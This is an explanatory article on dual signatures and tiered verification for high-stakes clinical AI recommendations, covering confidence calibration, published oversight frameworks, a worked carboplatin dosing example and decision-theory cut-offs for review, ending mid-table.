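# Dual signatures and tiered verification for high-stakes clinical AI recommendations

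## What dual signatures and tiered verification are

A dual signature requires two named people to each approve a recommendation before anyone acts on it. Tiered verification is the broader practice of matching the amount of checking to a recommendation's stakes, its uncertainty, or both. Hospitals used versions of each long before they had AI. Some proposals for clinical AI now combine the two by requiring extra checking, up to a second clinician's signature, when the stakes are high and the system's stated confidence passes a set figure such as 80 percent.

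*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes an oncology service in which an AI system drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient whose kidney function is declining. The dose is plausible, but it may not reflect the hospital's own protocol, a recent adjustment or the trend in the patient's blood tests. Suppose the system also reports 88 percent confidence in the dose. An oncologist will review the dose in any case as the first signer, the clinician who first decides on the AI recommendation. The hospital has to decide whether a second signer, perhaps a pharmacist, must also approve the dose, and whether the reported confidence should affect that decision.

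### What the 88 percent means

A confidence score is the system's stated probability that its own recommendation is right. An ordinary statistical classifier computes a probability for each possible answer, which the software can display. Confidence is harder to determine for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* explains that they generate text piece by piece and may present an answer confidently even when the underlying probabilities are very uncertain. One option is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had six models answer medical exam questions and then, in a second prompt, rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Such a score is also generated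 text, so it is not guaranteed to reflect how likely the answer is to be right.

Whether it does depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and observed accuracy. A well-calibrated system is right on 80 in 100 of the recommendations it scores at 80 percent. So if the oncology system is well calibrated, 12 in 100 doses with a score of 88 are wrong, which is a lot for chemotherapy. If it is badly calibrated, nobody knows how many are wrong until someone compares the scores with the correct answers.

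To be useful for deciding who checks what, a confidence score has to be generally higher on right answers than on wrong ones, as well as being well calibrated. A system that is right 80 percent of the time and attaches "80 percent" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its score cannot separate a safe recommendation from a dangerous one. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested AI models and physicians on heart tracings, and Google's Gemini gave an average confidence of 93.9 percent when it was right and 92.7 percent when it was wrong. The median was 95 percent in both groups, so no cut-off could have reliably separated right answers from wrong ones.

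### Disease risk is a different number

Many clinical systems display a disease-risk score, which estimates the probability that a patient has or will get a disease. It looks just like a confidence score, so people easily confuse the two.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, use the example of a patient who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5 percent or more. If a model puts his risk at 80 percent, and any plausible error still leaves it far above 5 percent, confidence that a biopsy is the right advice for him should be close to 100 percent, even though there is a one in five chance that he has no cancer. For another patient, with a 3 percent risk, confidence in advice against a biopsy might be 80 percent.

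The patient in Riley and colleagues' example is at the other extreme. Their fitted equation gives him a risk of 5.1 percent, so he should have the biopsy. Once they account for uncertainty in the model, his average estimated risk falls to 4.7 percent and the recommendation changes to no biopsy. Although his disease risk is low, confidence in either recommendation should also be low.

When the AI's output is "cancer", its risk score is also its confidence, so a risk of 80 percent means 80 percent confidence. When the output is "no cancer", confidence is 100 percent minus the risk score, so a 5 percent risk means 95 percent confidence. A hospital that applied an 80 percent confidence cut-off to raw risk scores would therefore classify its clearest negative cases as "unsure".

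Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, separate risk from certainty by sorting heart patients into four groups, high or low risk with high or low certainty. Their method lists every answer it cannot rule out at a chosen error rate, here 10 percent. A prediction counts as certain if one answer remains and uncertain if both "disease" and "no disease" remain. With the combination they preferred, predictions for about a third of the test patients were uncertain. The dataset had only 297 people, so the study illustrates the distinction but provides little evidence of how such groups would perform in a clinic.

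### Cut-offs and deferral

A cut-off is the score at which the required level of checking changes. Boie and colleagues suggest that a well-calibrated system could call for human review, or decline to answer, when its confidence drops below a safety limit. They also note that a stricter limit lets through fewer confident errors but holds back more correct answers, so no single limit suits every use. One can derive a cut-off from the harm of a missed error and the burden of a needless check.

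Deferral means passing a case to a clinician instead of accepting the AI output, and the auto-accept share is the fraction of cases that no clinician reviews. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) shows why this share is hard to interpret without knowing which cases were accepted. In its test on liver cancer, a small language model rated whether the clinical evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis, without seeing the main model's diagnosis. The software then accepted the top-ranked half of the cases. On 181 complete records, 98.9 percent of the accepted diagnoses passed. But the ranking had selected the easy cases, all of them hepatocellular carcinoma, and a plain search for cancer terms in the imaging reports matched the system's accuracy over the whole set. For a harder mix of patients, the design has a full-deferral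 tier, in which clinicians review every case.

### Reliance and independence

Deferral assumes that the clinician will judge well, but she may follow AI advice that is wrong (over-reliance) or reject AI advice that is right (under-reliance). The usual explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have led to its rejection. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) links automation bias to time pressure and heavy workload. It also describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which people monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. This complicates any review rule, because as the AI improves, reviewers meet fewer errors and become less ready for the next one.

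Under-reliance gets less attention but is easy to find. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a video trial on Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), examiners disregarded correct AI guidance in 15.95 percent of decisions.

A second signer is supposed to catch errors the first one missed. To do that, the second signer must check independently, without first seeing the other checker's answer. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives an example of how this can fail. A nurse holds up a syringe, says it contains 5 units of insulin, and asks a colleague to check it, so the colleague expects to see 5 units. ISMP also warns against treating the check as a mere co-signing requirement, and cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners thought independence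 was essential to a good double check. A protocol can easily require two signatures without requiring an independent check.

Unlike in the syringe example, two people checking an AI recommendation may both be influenced by the same draft. The pharmacist may work out her verdict on the chemotherapy dose without knowing the oncologist's, but if both have read the AI draft with the same 88 percent beside it, her verdict still depends on the AI. Pfeiffer (2020) points out that two people checking a medication can both make errors because of the same noise, confusing label or bias in how they take in information. A wrong dose on both screens could have much the same effect as a confusing label. The AI also cannot simply replace one of the two checkers. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* advises against counting agreement between clinician and model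 as independent confirmation, because both may reason from the same incomplete data.

### Two opposite triggers

Proposals differ on whether low or high confidence should trigger more checking. Under the first trigger, low confidence leads to more checking because the system is more likely to be wrong. Boie and colleagues' safety limit works this way. Under the second trigger, high confidence combined with high stakes leads to more checking because clinicians act on those recommendations and question them least. For example, if the cut-off is 80 percent and the system recommends a chemotherapy dose with 88 percent confidence, the oncologist signs alone under the first trigger, but a pharmacist must also sign under the second.

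If the system is well calibrated, the first trigger directs checking to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. For example, if such a system scored 800 high-stakes recommendations at 95 percent confidence and 200 at 60 percent, about 40 of the first group and 80 of the second would be wrong. Reviewers would find one error for every two or three cases they checked in the second group, compared with one in twenty in the first.

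But that count leaves out the first signer. Suppose the low scores make her more careful, so she catches 70 of the 80 errors in the unsure group but only 5 of the 40 in the confident group. The second signer then has 10 errors left to find in the 200 unsure cases, or 35 in the 800 confident ones. The yield per signature is nearly equal, and most of the remaining errors are in the confident group. The case for the second trigger therefore depends on how much less carefully clinicians read confident advice, which testing the AI alone cannot show.

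Some evidence suggests that clinicians let advice stand more often when its stated confidence is high. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that, under a scoring scheme meant to build trust, clinicians overrode 1.7 percent of predictions with 90 to 99 percent confidence, against about 33 percent overall. The paper presents this as a success, and it may be one, since clinicians should rarely override advice that is rarely wrong. The figure would support the second trigger only if the advice they let stand included a fair number of errors, which an override rate cannot show.

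In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a team of AI agents in the roles of nurse, physician and specialist, which review a case in up to three tiers and can escalate it to a human. Escalations to a human tended to come at higher confidence, and where confidence exceeded 90 percent, the agents had mostly rated the case as high or critical risk. This resembles the second trigger, but here each agent's confidence is in its own risk rating. High confidence that a patient is in danger is a good reason to call a doctor, whether or not confident treatment advice should be double-checked.

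A hospital could adopt both triggers at once. Every high-stakes recommendation would then get an extra check whatever its confidence score, and the score would matter only for other recommendations or for choosing the kind of check. Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, come close to this. In their clinical example, a second clinician must always independently review and co-sign a change to a drug with a narrow therapeutic window (a small gap between a useful dose and a harmful one), regardless of the score. A separate rule sends cases to human review when the system's uncertainty crosses a threshold.

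### The older practices behind the idea

The closest precedent for the dual signature is the two-person medication check, in which one practitioner prepares or calculates a dose and a second verifies it before the patient gets it. ISMP explicitly recommends this for only a small selection of high-risk drugs and tasks, such as intravenous chemotherapy or insulin. Another precedent is double reading in breast screening, in which two radiologists each read the same image. Usually every image gets two readers, even if it looks easy. Tiering by case comes from the clinical laboratory, where software releases routine test results automatically and holds unusual ones for staff to review, such as a value outside set limits or a sudden jump from the patient's previous result. These laboratory rules are the closest of the three practices to the first trigger. None of the three adds checks to a result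 because an algorithm reported high confidence in it.

### What would show that a protocol works

The outcome that matters is how many wrong actions reach patients, compared with how many would have without the extra check. Other measures are easier to collect but less informative. A log of second signatures shows only that people signed. A count of errors caught can overstate a protocol's benefit, because a pharmacist or nurse might have stopped some of those errors later.

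Dual signatures prevent some errors but also cause false vetoes, in which a signer refuses a correct recommendation. These add up quickly when the AI is usually right. In the invented example, the confident group held 760 right recommendations and 35 wrong ones that the first signer had missed. A second signer who stops 20 of the 35 wrong ones but refuses one in twenty of the right ones produces 38 false vetoes. That could still be worthwhile if a false veto only leads to a phone call, while a wrong dose would kill the patient. It is much less worthwhile in an emergency, where the delay itself may harm the patient. Pan and colleagues accept that urgent care may need an immediate override, with review afterwards.

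The remaining drawback is staff time. At five minutes each, 800 second signatures take about 67 hours. BMJ (2026) notes that clinicians asked to oversee AI are already working at the limits of their time and attention, and ISMP reports that lack of time is a recurring theme in double checks that failed. Overusing second signatures can therefore make them less effective at catching errors, as well as taking more time. Pan and colleagues, who want second review for high-stakes or contested cases, acknowledge that their framework has no prospective evidence yet on workflow or patient outcomes. A direct test would compare similar wards with and without the second signature, and count the wrong doses given, the right doses refused, and the hours spent and lost.

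## How published protocols assign tiers, triggers and signatures

Nobody seems to have published a protocol that requires a second signature once an AI recommendation passes 80 percent confidence. Searches of the web, PubMed and preprint servers, including one in Chinese, found no such protocol and no trial of one, although the latest searches looked for protocols and could have missed a trial. The closest match is the example by Kang, Yang and Amin, in which a second clinician co-signs changes to certain drugs regardless of the confidence score.

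In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, 80 percent is a share of cases to auto-accept, which the hospital fixes in advance. The main test used a share of 50 percent, and alternative runs used 20 or 80 percent. The hospital also sets the pass rate that accepted cases must reach, which was 95 percent in the main test. Accepting the top-ranked 80 percent of cases differs from accepting every case that scores above 80. If no case scored above 70, a score cut-off of 80 would accept none, while the share rule would still put forward the top-ranked 80 percent.

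The published protocols are design documents. They describe what their authors think hospitals should do, and they cannot show that fewer wrong doses reach patients. Most of the designs are untested. A hospital in Shenzhen has put one into use, but its published results include no error rates for the check.

### Four reasons to check more

Pan and colleagues give the most detailed account of when a recommendation needs more checking. They ask hospitals to grade each AI-supported recommendation on four dimensions, any of which can trigger extra verification.

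- Harm severity is how badly the patient could be hurt if the recommendation is wrong.
- Irreversibility and time criticality cover what happens next. A clinic can rebook a follow-up appointment, but nobody can take back a drug that has gone into a vein.
- Uncertainty or conflict includes doubt on the model's part, weak sources, and disagreement between the AI and the clinician.
- Equity sensitivity applies where algorithmic bias could plausibly distort the recommendation.

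A doctor can rarely detect bias from a single case, so Pan and colleagues want the hospital to define the equity-sensitive situations in advance. It might list decisions where its audits found worse performance for some group of patients. The software could then request a check automatically, for example when a patient falls outside the population used to validate the model. Clinicians can also request one.

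The AI's confidence score affects only the uncertainty trigger, for which Pan and colleagues propose no specific threshold. Departments may set different thresholds, provided that they make the logic explicit and auditable and recalibrate it periodically. The chemotherapy dose with 88 percent confidence would need a check even if the score were 99 percent, because a wrong dose could do serious and permanent harm. A score of 55 percent would add another reason for the check.

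Reversible, low-uncertainty tasks need only a brief look. For more serious tasks, the clinician should reason independently and then attest to the decision by recording that she has checked it and why she accepts it. Pan and colleagues want free-text fields for the specifics of the case, because clinicians can easily fill in a standard form with the same phrase every time. They reserve mandatory pauses for high-risk decisions, and they expect hospitals to monitor how often staff override the AI, how often they bypass the checks, and how burdensome the checks are.

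### Tiers 0 to 3

The triggers work alongside a set of tiers that limit what the AI may do. The hospital splits a workflow into tasks and gives each one a starting tier based on clinical risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much the task depends on a physician's judgment. It then applies the four triggers to see whether the task needs stricter review, and finally decides who may act on the output and who must supervise.

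| Tier | Example tasks | What the AI may do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: nondelegable | Final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing, choice of treatment, withholding urgent care | Offer information or options | A physician decides and attests; high-stakes or contested cases get a second review |
| 1: assistive | Drafting notes; summarising past results or medication history | Draft, extract and summarise | A clinician checks for errors and omissions |
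| 2: supervised analysis | Preliminary lists of possible diagnoses; flagging drug interactions or kidney-related dose concerns | Suggest, flag or draft options | A clinician accepts, changes or rejects the output, with a pharmacist's input where relevant; high-harm cases go to second review |
| 3: conditionally delegated | Follow-up scheduling, monitoring reminders, low-risk triage of stable outpatients | Recommend or start predefined steps | Staff monitor afterwards and handle exceptions |

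Tiers are numbered by how much the AI may do, so a higher number does not mean less checking. Tier 2 work, for example, gets closer review than tier 1 work. A task moves to a stricter tier if the patient becomes unstable, the data are incomplete, or the consequences of an error become harder to reverse.

The same software can fall into two tiers with one patient. Warning that a dose may be too high for the patient's failing kidneys is tier 2 work, while drafting the new dose contributes to a tier 0 decision. But the tier 0 label does not guarantee that a physician is really deciding. If the oncologist accepts every drafted dose unchanged, the AI is in effect setting the doses.

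### A second review is not a second signature

Pan and colleagues reserve second review for cases with high severity, irreversibility, time criticality, substantial uncertainty, conflict with the clinician's judgment, or an equity concern. Read literally, this list requires second review when any one of these is present, which would cover most decisions in an oncology service. That conflicts with their own warning that safeguards turn into background noise if hospitals apply them too widely. A hospital adopting the framework would have to set narrower criteria itself.

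Pan and colleagues recommend a team review for changes to chemotherapy doses. The physician consults pharmacists, nurses and specialists, and the software logs each person's input. But the physician makes the final decision, and they say the review is not meant to duplicate individual verification. A pharmacist who thinks the dose is too high can therefore record an objection but cannot stop the dose by refusing to sign. The pharmacist also doesn't have to work out an answer before seeing the oncologist's. A hospital that wanted a dual signature with an independent check would have to add both rules.

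Urgency is a reason to review a recommendation more carefully, but it also leaves less time to do so. When there is some time, Pan and colleagues suggest a rapid confirmation with explicit roles for everyone. When there is none, they suggest using the emergency override and documenting a review afterwards. They warn that the override needs explicit criteria because staff could overuse it, underuse it or apply it inconsistently.

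The framework synthesizes existing literature, without new data or a formal process for reaching expert consensus. Pan and colleagues say it lacks prospective evidence, including evidence on clinician acceptance, unintended consequences, workflow and patient outcomes. They recommend starting with small pilots.

### What other designs use as a trigger

The simplest schemes assign tiers by type of task. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) uses traffic-light colours. Green tasks, such as drafting patient leaflets, need ordinary professional review. Yellow tasks, which include diagnostic suggestions, treatment prompts and medication summaries, require local validation, human review and an audit trail. Red tasks, such as autonomous prescribing, should be avoided without formal evidence and governance. A clinician can remember this scheme on a busy ward, but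 it ignores differences between patients, so a treatment prompt is yellow whether the patient's kidneys are healthy or failing.

Other schemes of this kind differ mainly in what the reviewer has to do. For its middle tier, *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* compares the AI's output to advice from a reference source or a junior colleague, which nobody should act on without scrutiny. Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, suggest that vetted peer clinicians verify AI answers, with oversight proportional to the possible harm, but they define no tiers.

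*Digital Nutrition Care Ecosystem* defines three risk levels and lists the information required for each task. Advice on restricting potassium, for instance, requires recent laboratory values, kidney function and current medications. If any of these is missing, the system should ask for it or decline to answer. This rule could catch errors that a confidence score would miss, since a model can assign high confidence to a dose without having the latest kidney result.

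A drug list is a more precise trigger. 广西电子商务企业联合会, a trade federation of e-commerce companies in Guangxi, southern China, uses one in its *AI-Assisted Clinical Medication Management Specifications* (2026), which is a discussion draft and not an adopted standard. The list includes certain antibiotics and cancer drugs, anticoagulants such as warfarin, long courses of high-dose steroids, and narcotics. When the AI gives advice on a listed drug, a senior physician or pharmacist must re-check the advice before anyone dispenses the drug. The software also displays a confidence score from 0 to 100, but the score doesn't affect who checks the advice.

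The draft does not require the re-checker to be a different person from the prescriber, so a senior oncologist could apparently re-check her own order. The Guangxi federation requires more independence in audits of the AI. Every six months, the hospital must test the system on at least 200 new prescriptions against three senior pharmacists who assess them independently. The federation also says clinicians should accept between 60 and 90 percent of the AI's suggestions, and warns that a higher rate may mean they rely on it too much.

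At the Shenzhen hospital described in *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model performs syndrome differentiation, the step in traditional Chinese medicine that sorts a patient's signs and symptoms into a pattern to guide treatment. Software compares the model's answer with structured data, such as recorded symptoms and laboratory tests, and raises a high-risk alert if they are inconsistent. A physician with at least three years' experience in the specialty then reviews every answer alongside the original data, whether or not the software raised an alert. The physician can accept the answer, change it and give a reason, or reject it and write a new one. The system logs every override.

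This is a two-step check with one signature. The automated step can catch an answer that contradicts the record, but not one that follows logically from a wrong record. The evaluation compared 108 patients before the new ward system with 108 after it. Afterward, nurses walked less, spent less time on documentation and responded to alerts faster. Peng and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers the software flagged or how many the physicians corrected, so we cannot judge the check itself from these improvements.

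Some designs put more models between the first answer and the human. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026), cheap models sort the incoming cases, mid-priced models screen them for discrepancies, and the most capable models judge the ambiguous or risky ones. Humans see only the cases that are still unresolved or high-stakes. The reasoning is that a mid-priced model raises so many false alarms that sending them all to clinicians would make the real problems hard to find.

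A dangerous case never reaches a human if an early model mistakes it for a routine one. Zabolotnii and colleagues propose three measures for this part of the system: the share of escalations that were necessary, the cost of each tier, and the reduction in false alarms. None of these counts the cases a model should have escalated but didn't. The proposal is conceptual, and all three authors list an affiliation with the company healthPrecision.

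Some designs use the AI's confidence as a trigger. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) asked clinicians about an AI prescribing agent that stops and hands the case over when its confidence falls below a threshold, and no majority agreed on who should set that threshold. The agents built by Kim and colleagues escalate based on confidence as well as assessed risk, fixed rules, explicit flags and whether the agents agree with each other. None of these designs uses high confidence as a reason to require a second signature.

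### Who sees what, and who wins an argument

The most specific rules for handling disagreement between AI and clinicians come from ultrasound. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) grades AI tools by function. Guidance on capturing images carries the least risk, followed by automated measurements, computer-aided diagnosis and report drafting. If the AI's output conflicts with the sonographer's finding, the sonographer first re-checks the input, then repeats the scan or measurement by hand. If the results still differ, the sonographer's finding becomes the primary result, with the AI's output flagged beside it, and the case goes to the interpreting physician before anyone finalises the report.

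Elnaeem also treats the two directions of disagreement differently. An AI diagnosis that is more reassuring than the sonographer's must never lower the recorded level of concern without a physician's review. This rule is a low-effort way to limit over-reliance on the AI where false reassurance is the main danger. Like the rest of the proposal, it is one author's untested recommendation.

| Design | What triggers a tier or check | Who signs | Does the second signer see the first answer? | How disagreement is settled |
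|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Harm, irreversibility or urgency, uncertainty or conflict, equity | Physician, with recorded input from colleagues in some cases | Not specified | Physician decides and the log keeps the reasons |
| Guangxi federation, medication draft | Drug class | Prescriber, then a senior physician or pharmacist | Not specified | Clinician can overrule the AI and record why; no rule for two clinicians |
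| Peng and colleagues | Every AI syndrome differentiation | One physician | No second signer | Physician accepts, changes or rejects |
| Zabolotnii and colleagues | Risk or ambiguity left by the previous model | One human reviewer, for cases that get that far | No second signer | A stronger model judges, then a human |
| Abdelqader and colleagues | Type of task | One clinician | No second signer | Clinician decides |
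| Elnaeem | Type of AI tool | Sonographer or physician, depending on the country | Yes, in a dispute: the physician gets the sonographer's finding and the AI's | Re-check, repeat by hand, flag, escalate |

Nearly all of these rules cover a human who disagrees with a machine, and they are easy to write because the human's decision stands. Dual signatures are harder to write rules for because two qualified people can disagree with each other. The only clear answer to that in the table is that the physician decides.

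Any rule triggered by disagreement also misses errors that everyone shares. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of double reading for photographs of the back of the eye, points out that arbitration can correct an AI error only if the human readers do not make the same one. For this reason, *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* recommends that clinicians form their own view of a high-risk case before they consult the AI.

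### A chemotherapy dose from draft to infusion

No published design covers every step in handling a high-stakes dose, so a hospital would have to combine several. It could take its tiers and triggers from Pan and colleagues, borrow rules from the other designs, and add a true dual signature, but nobody has tested this combination.

The patient is due for carboplatin, and her kidney function is falling. Doctors commonly calculate the dose in milligrams with the Calvert formula, which multiplies a target exposure, here 5, by the kidneys' filtration rate plus 25. Three weeks ago her filtration rate was 60 millilitres per minute, which would give 5 × (60 + 25) = 425 mg. This morning it was 40, which gives 5 × (40 + 25) = 325 mg. A dose based on the old result would be 31 percent too high.

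1. The software checks that the required data are present. The hospital accepts kidney results up to 28 days old, so the old one passes, and the AI drafts 425 mg with 88 percent confidence shortly before the new result arrives. The log records the data used and their dates, the versions of the model and its knowledge base, the draft dose and the score. Nobody signs at this stage.

2. The software classifies the task. Chemotherapy dosing is tier 0, and both harm severity and irreversibility call for more checking, so it requests a second signer. The 88 percent plays no part in this. The log records which triggers applied.

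3. The oncologist, as first signer, calculates a dose before the software shows her the AI's draft. Unfortunately she opened the patient's results before the new one came in, so she also gets 425 mg. When she sees that the AI agrees, she signs. The log records her own figure, the AI's, her reason for accepting and the time.

4. A pharmacist, as second signer, gets the patient's data and the treatment plan, but neither of the two doses. He uses the new kidney result and gets 325 mg. The log records his figure and the result he used. The software compares the two human figures, finds a gap larger than the hospital allows, and blocks the dose.

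5. Once both have signed the same figure, the pharmacy prepares the drug. The oncologist tells the patient that an AI tool supported the calculation, that she reviewed it, and what remains uncertain. She adds that the patient may ask questions or, where the law and ethics allow, decline the use of AI. Pan and colleagues recommend all four points for consequential decisions.

The agreement between the oncologist and the AI in step 3 was no evidence that the dose was right, because both had used the same old number. The pharmacist caught the error because he started from the data. If the software had shown him "425 mg, 88 percent, approved by oncology", he might still have noticed the new result, but he would have had less reason to look. The example doesn't show how often a second check catches such errors in real hospitals.

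### When the signers disagree

The two signers can start with the sequence Elnaeem proposes for disputes with an AI. They compare inputs and find they used different kidney results. The oncologist recalculates, gets 325 mg and signs again. The log keeps both of her figures and the reason for the change, so that the hospital can later ask whether 28 days is too long.

The oncologist and pharmacist may still disagree after this step. For example, the oncologist may suspect that the new result is a laboratory error and still want to give 425 mg. A repeat blood test might settle the question, but if it does not, the hospital needs a rule that it wrote beforehand. Under Pan and colleagues' framework, the oncologist decides and records why. This avoids a stalemate but lets her overrule the pharmacist, who was there to catch her mistake. Under a strict dual signature, the pharmacist's refusal blocks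 the dose, so a mistaken refusal could delay treatment that the patient needs.

A third person could break the tie, perhaps another senior oncologist who first sees only the data. The hospital should not default to the lower dose, because too little chemotherapy can also harm the patient. Whichever rule it chooses, the log should record both figures, both reasons, and who made the final decision. The Guangxi federation would have a hospital committee analyse records of disagreement with the AI every month to find drugs or diseases on which the AI is often wrong. The committee could also review disputes between signers.

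### When nobody is available to sign

A missing signer is a different problem from a refusal, and the software should not treat silence as consent. A companion draft for diagnostic tests, 广西电子商务企业联合会's *AI+ Clinical Auxiliary Examination Management Specification* (2026), has a similar rule for critical AI alerts. If no doctor acknowledges one within a set time, such as 30 minutes, the system notifies the head of department and the hospital's medical affairs office. For the carboplatin dose, an unanswered request could go to the on-call pharmacist and then to the head of pharmacy. Planned chemotherapy can often wait a few hours for this.

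The published rules conflict on what to do when waiting would endanger the patient. Pan and colleagues' override lets the physician act first. The Guangxi federation allows emergency departments, intensive care units and chemotherapy day wards to simplify the process, but a physician or pharmacist must still confirm the AI's advice. For drugs on its high-risk list, the federation forbids dispensing before the re-check and makes no exception for emergencies.

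A hospital could reconcile the two by allowing one signature only when the oncologist records why the dose cannot wait and whom she tried to reach. The pharmacist would then do the same blind calculation as soon as possible, ideally while there is still time to stop the infusion or monitor the patient more closely. The hospital should count how often each department uses this exception. If a ward regularly gives chemotherapy on one signature because no pharmacist works there at night, it has a staffing problem that emergency reviews will not fix.

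## Choosing the confidence cut-off and the case of 80 percent

A confidence cut-off determines how much staff time a hospital spends to prevent an error. The right cut-off depends on how bad the error would be, how much staff time a check takes, and how often reviewers catch errors. Decision theory combines these into a simple formula, which shows what a hospital would have to assume to justify a cut-off of 80 percent. The formula cannot show whether second signatures reduce errors, because the reviewers' success rate is one of its inputs.

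### When a review is worth its cost

In the simplest case, a recommendation takes effect unless one reviewer stops it. Four quantities matter.

- p is the chance that the recommendation is right. If the system is well calibrated, this is its confidence score.
- d is the share of wrong recommendations that a review catches.
- H is the harm done by an error that nobody catches.
- C is the cost of one review, including any delay.

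H and C must be in the same unit, such as money or staff time. The recommendation is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a review then catches the error with probability d. On average, a review therefore prevents (1 − p)dH of harm. It costs C whether or not it finds anything, so it is worth doing when

(1 − p)dH > C

Dividing both sides by dH and rearranging gives

p < 1 − C/(dH)

The right-hand side is the cut-off. For example, suppose a review takes five minutes and catches half of all errors, and the hospital would spend up to 500 minutes of staff time to prevent one error. The cut-off is then 1 − 5/(0.5 × 500), or 98 percent. At 97 percent confidence, 100 reviews take 500 minutes and catch 1.5 errors on average, which is worth 750 minutes. At 99 percent confidence, 100 reviews take just as long but catch only half an error on average, which is worth 250 minutes.

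The cut-off rises when errors are more harmful. It falls when reviewers catch fewer errors, because each review then prevents less harm. If reviewers catch so few errors that dH is smaller than C, no review is worth doing at any score. A hospital in that position should improve its reviews before adding more.

The formula leaves out false vetoes, in which a reviewer refuses a correct recommendation. Suppose reviewers refuse a share v of correct recommendations, and each refusal causes a loss of V. A review is then worth doing when (1 − p)dH > C + pvV, which lowers the cut-off to (dH − C)/(dH + vV). If the loss from an uncaught error, H, is 1,000 times C and reviewers catch half of the errors, the cut-off without false vetoes is 99.8 percent. If reviewers also refuse one in twenty correct recommendations, and V is 100 times C, the cut-off falls to 98.8 percent.

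### Chow's rule and treatment thresholds

The idea behind the formula comes from research on machines that recognise written characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings to find the best recognition system. In a rejection, the machine leaves the character unnamed, much as a clinical system defers a case.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state Chow's rule for two possible answers. The system rejects a case when the probability of the more likely answer is below a threshold, which depends on the relative losses from an error and a rejection. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a rejection has a loss of 0.2, and the system answers only when its probability of being right is above 0.8. If an error has a loss of 1, this is the formula above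 with d = 1, which assumes that every rejected case ends in the right answer. An 80 percent cut-off is then appropriate when an error is five times as bad as a review. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, an error has to be ten times as bad as a review to justify the same cut-off.

In the same example, the system accepts "disease" for disease-risk scores above 80 percent and "no disease" for scores below 20 percent, and it rejects everything in between. It treats 88 percent and 96 percent identically because both are above the cut-off. A score therefore does not have to be exact, as long as it puts each case on the correct side of the cut-off.

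Hellman and Raviv also derive a limit that helps with planning staff time. The share of cases below the cut-off cannot exceed the system's overall error rate divided by one minus the cut-off. If a calibrated system is wrong on 5 percent of all cases, at most 25 percent of its cases can score below 80 percent, because each of those has more than a one in five chance of being wrong. For the same system, a cut-off of 95 percent or higher removes the limit, and every case might need review.

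Medicine has a parallel idea in the treatment threshold, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace to Pauker and Kassirer. Treatment brings a net benefit to a patient who has the disease and a net harm to one who does not. A doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating when the chance of disease times the benefit equals the chance of no disease times the harm. Solving for the chance of disease gives

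treatment threshold = 1/(1 + benefit/harm)

If the benefit is 19 times the harm, the threshold is 5 percent, the figure at which Riley and colleagues' patient would choose a biopsy. A threshold of 80 percent would mean that the harm of treating a healthy patient is four times the benefit of treating a sick one.

This threshold determines whether to treat, while a confidence cut-off determines whether to check. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) comes closer to the question of checking because it adds a diagnostic test. The doctor withholds treatment when the probability of disease is below a lower threshold and treats without testing when it is above an upper one. Between the two, the doctor tests and bases the decision on the result. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is and on the benefits and risks of treatment. A second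 signature resembles such a test because it takes time, can be wrong, and is useful only if it could change what happens to the patient.

Action thresholds vary widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, with chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's values in their formula, so a patient who cares twice as much about the harms of treatment has a threshold twice as high. They also note that clinicians have made little use of the original model because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from those used in practice. AI cut-offs based on the estimated consequences of errors could meet the same resistance, and it wouldn't always be clear whether the estimates or the clinicians' habits were at fault.

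### What a cut-off of 80 percent implies

If reviewers catch half of the errors, a cut-off of 80 percent is right only when an uncaught error is 10 times as bad as a review. If a review takes five minutes, preventing an error is then treated as worth 50 minutes of staff time. That could be reasonable for a badly timed follow-up appointment, but it is far too low for a wrong chemotherapy dose. If the dose error is 1,000 times as bad as a review, equivalent to about two working weeks of a pharmacist's time, the cut-off rises to 99.8 percent. Even two weeks seems too low a value for preventing an error that could kill someone.

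| Harm of an uncaught error | Cut-off if reviews catch 20% of errors | If they catch 50% | If they catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
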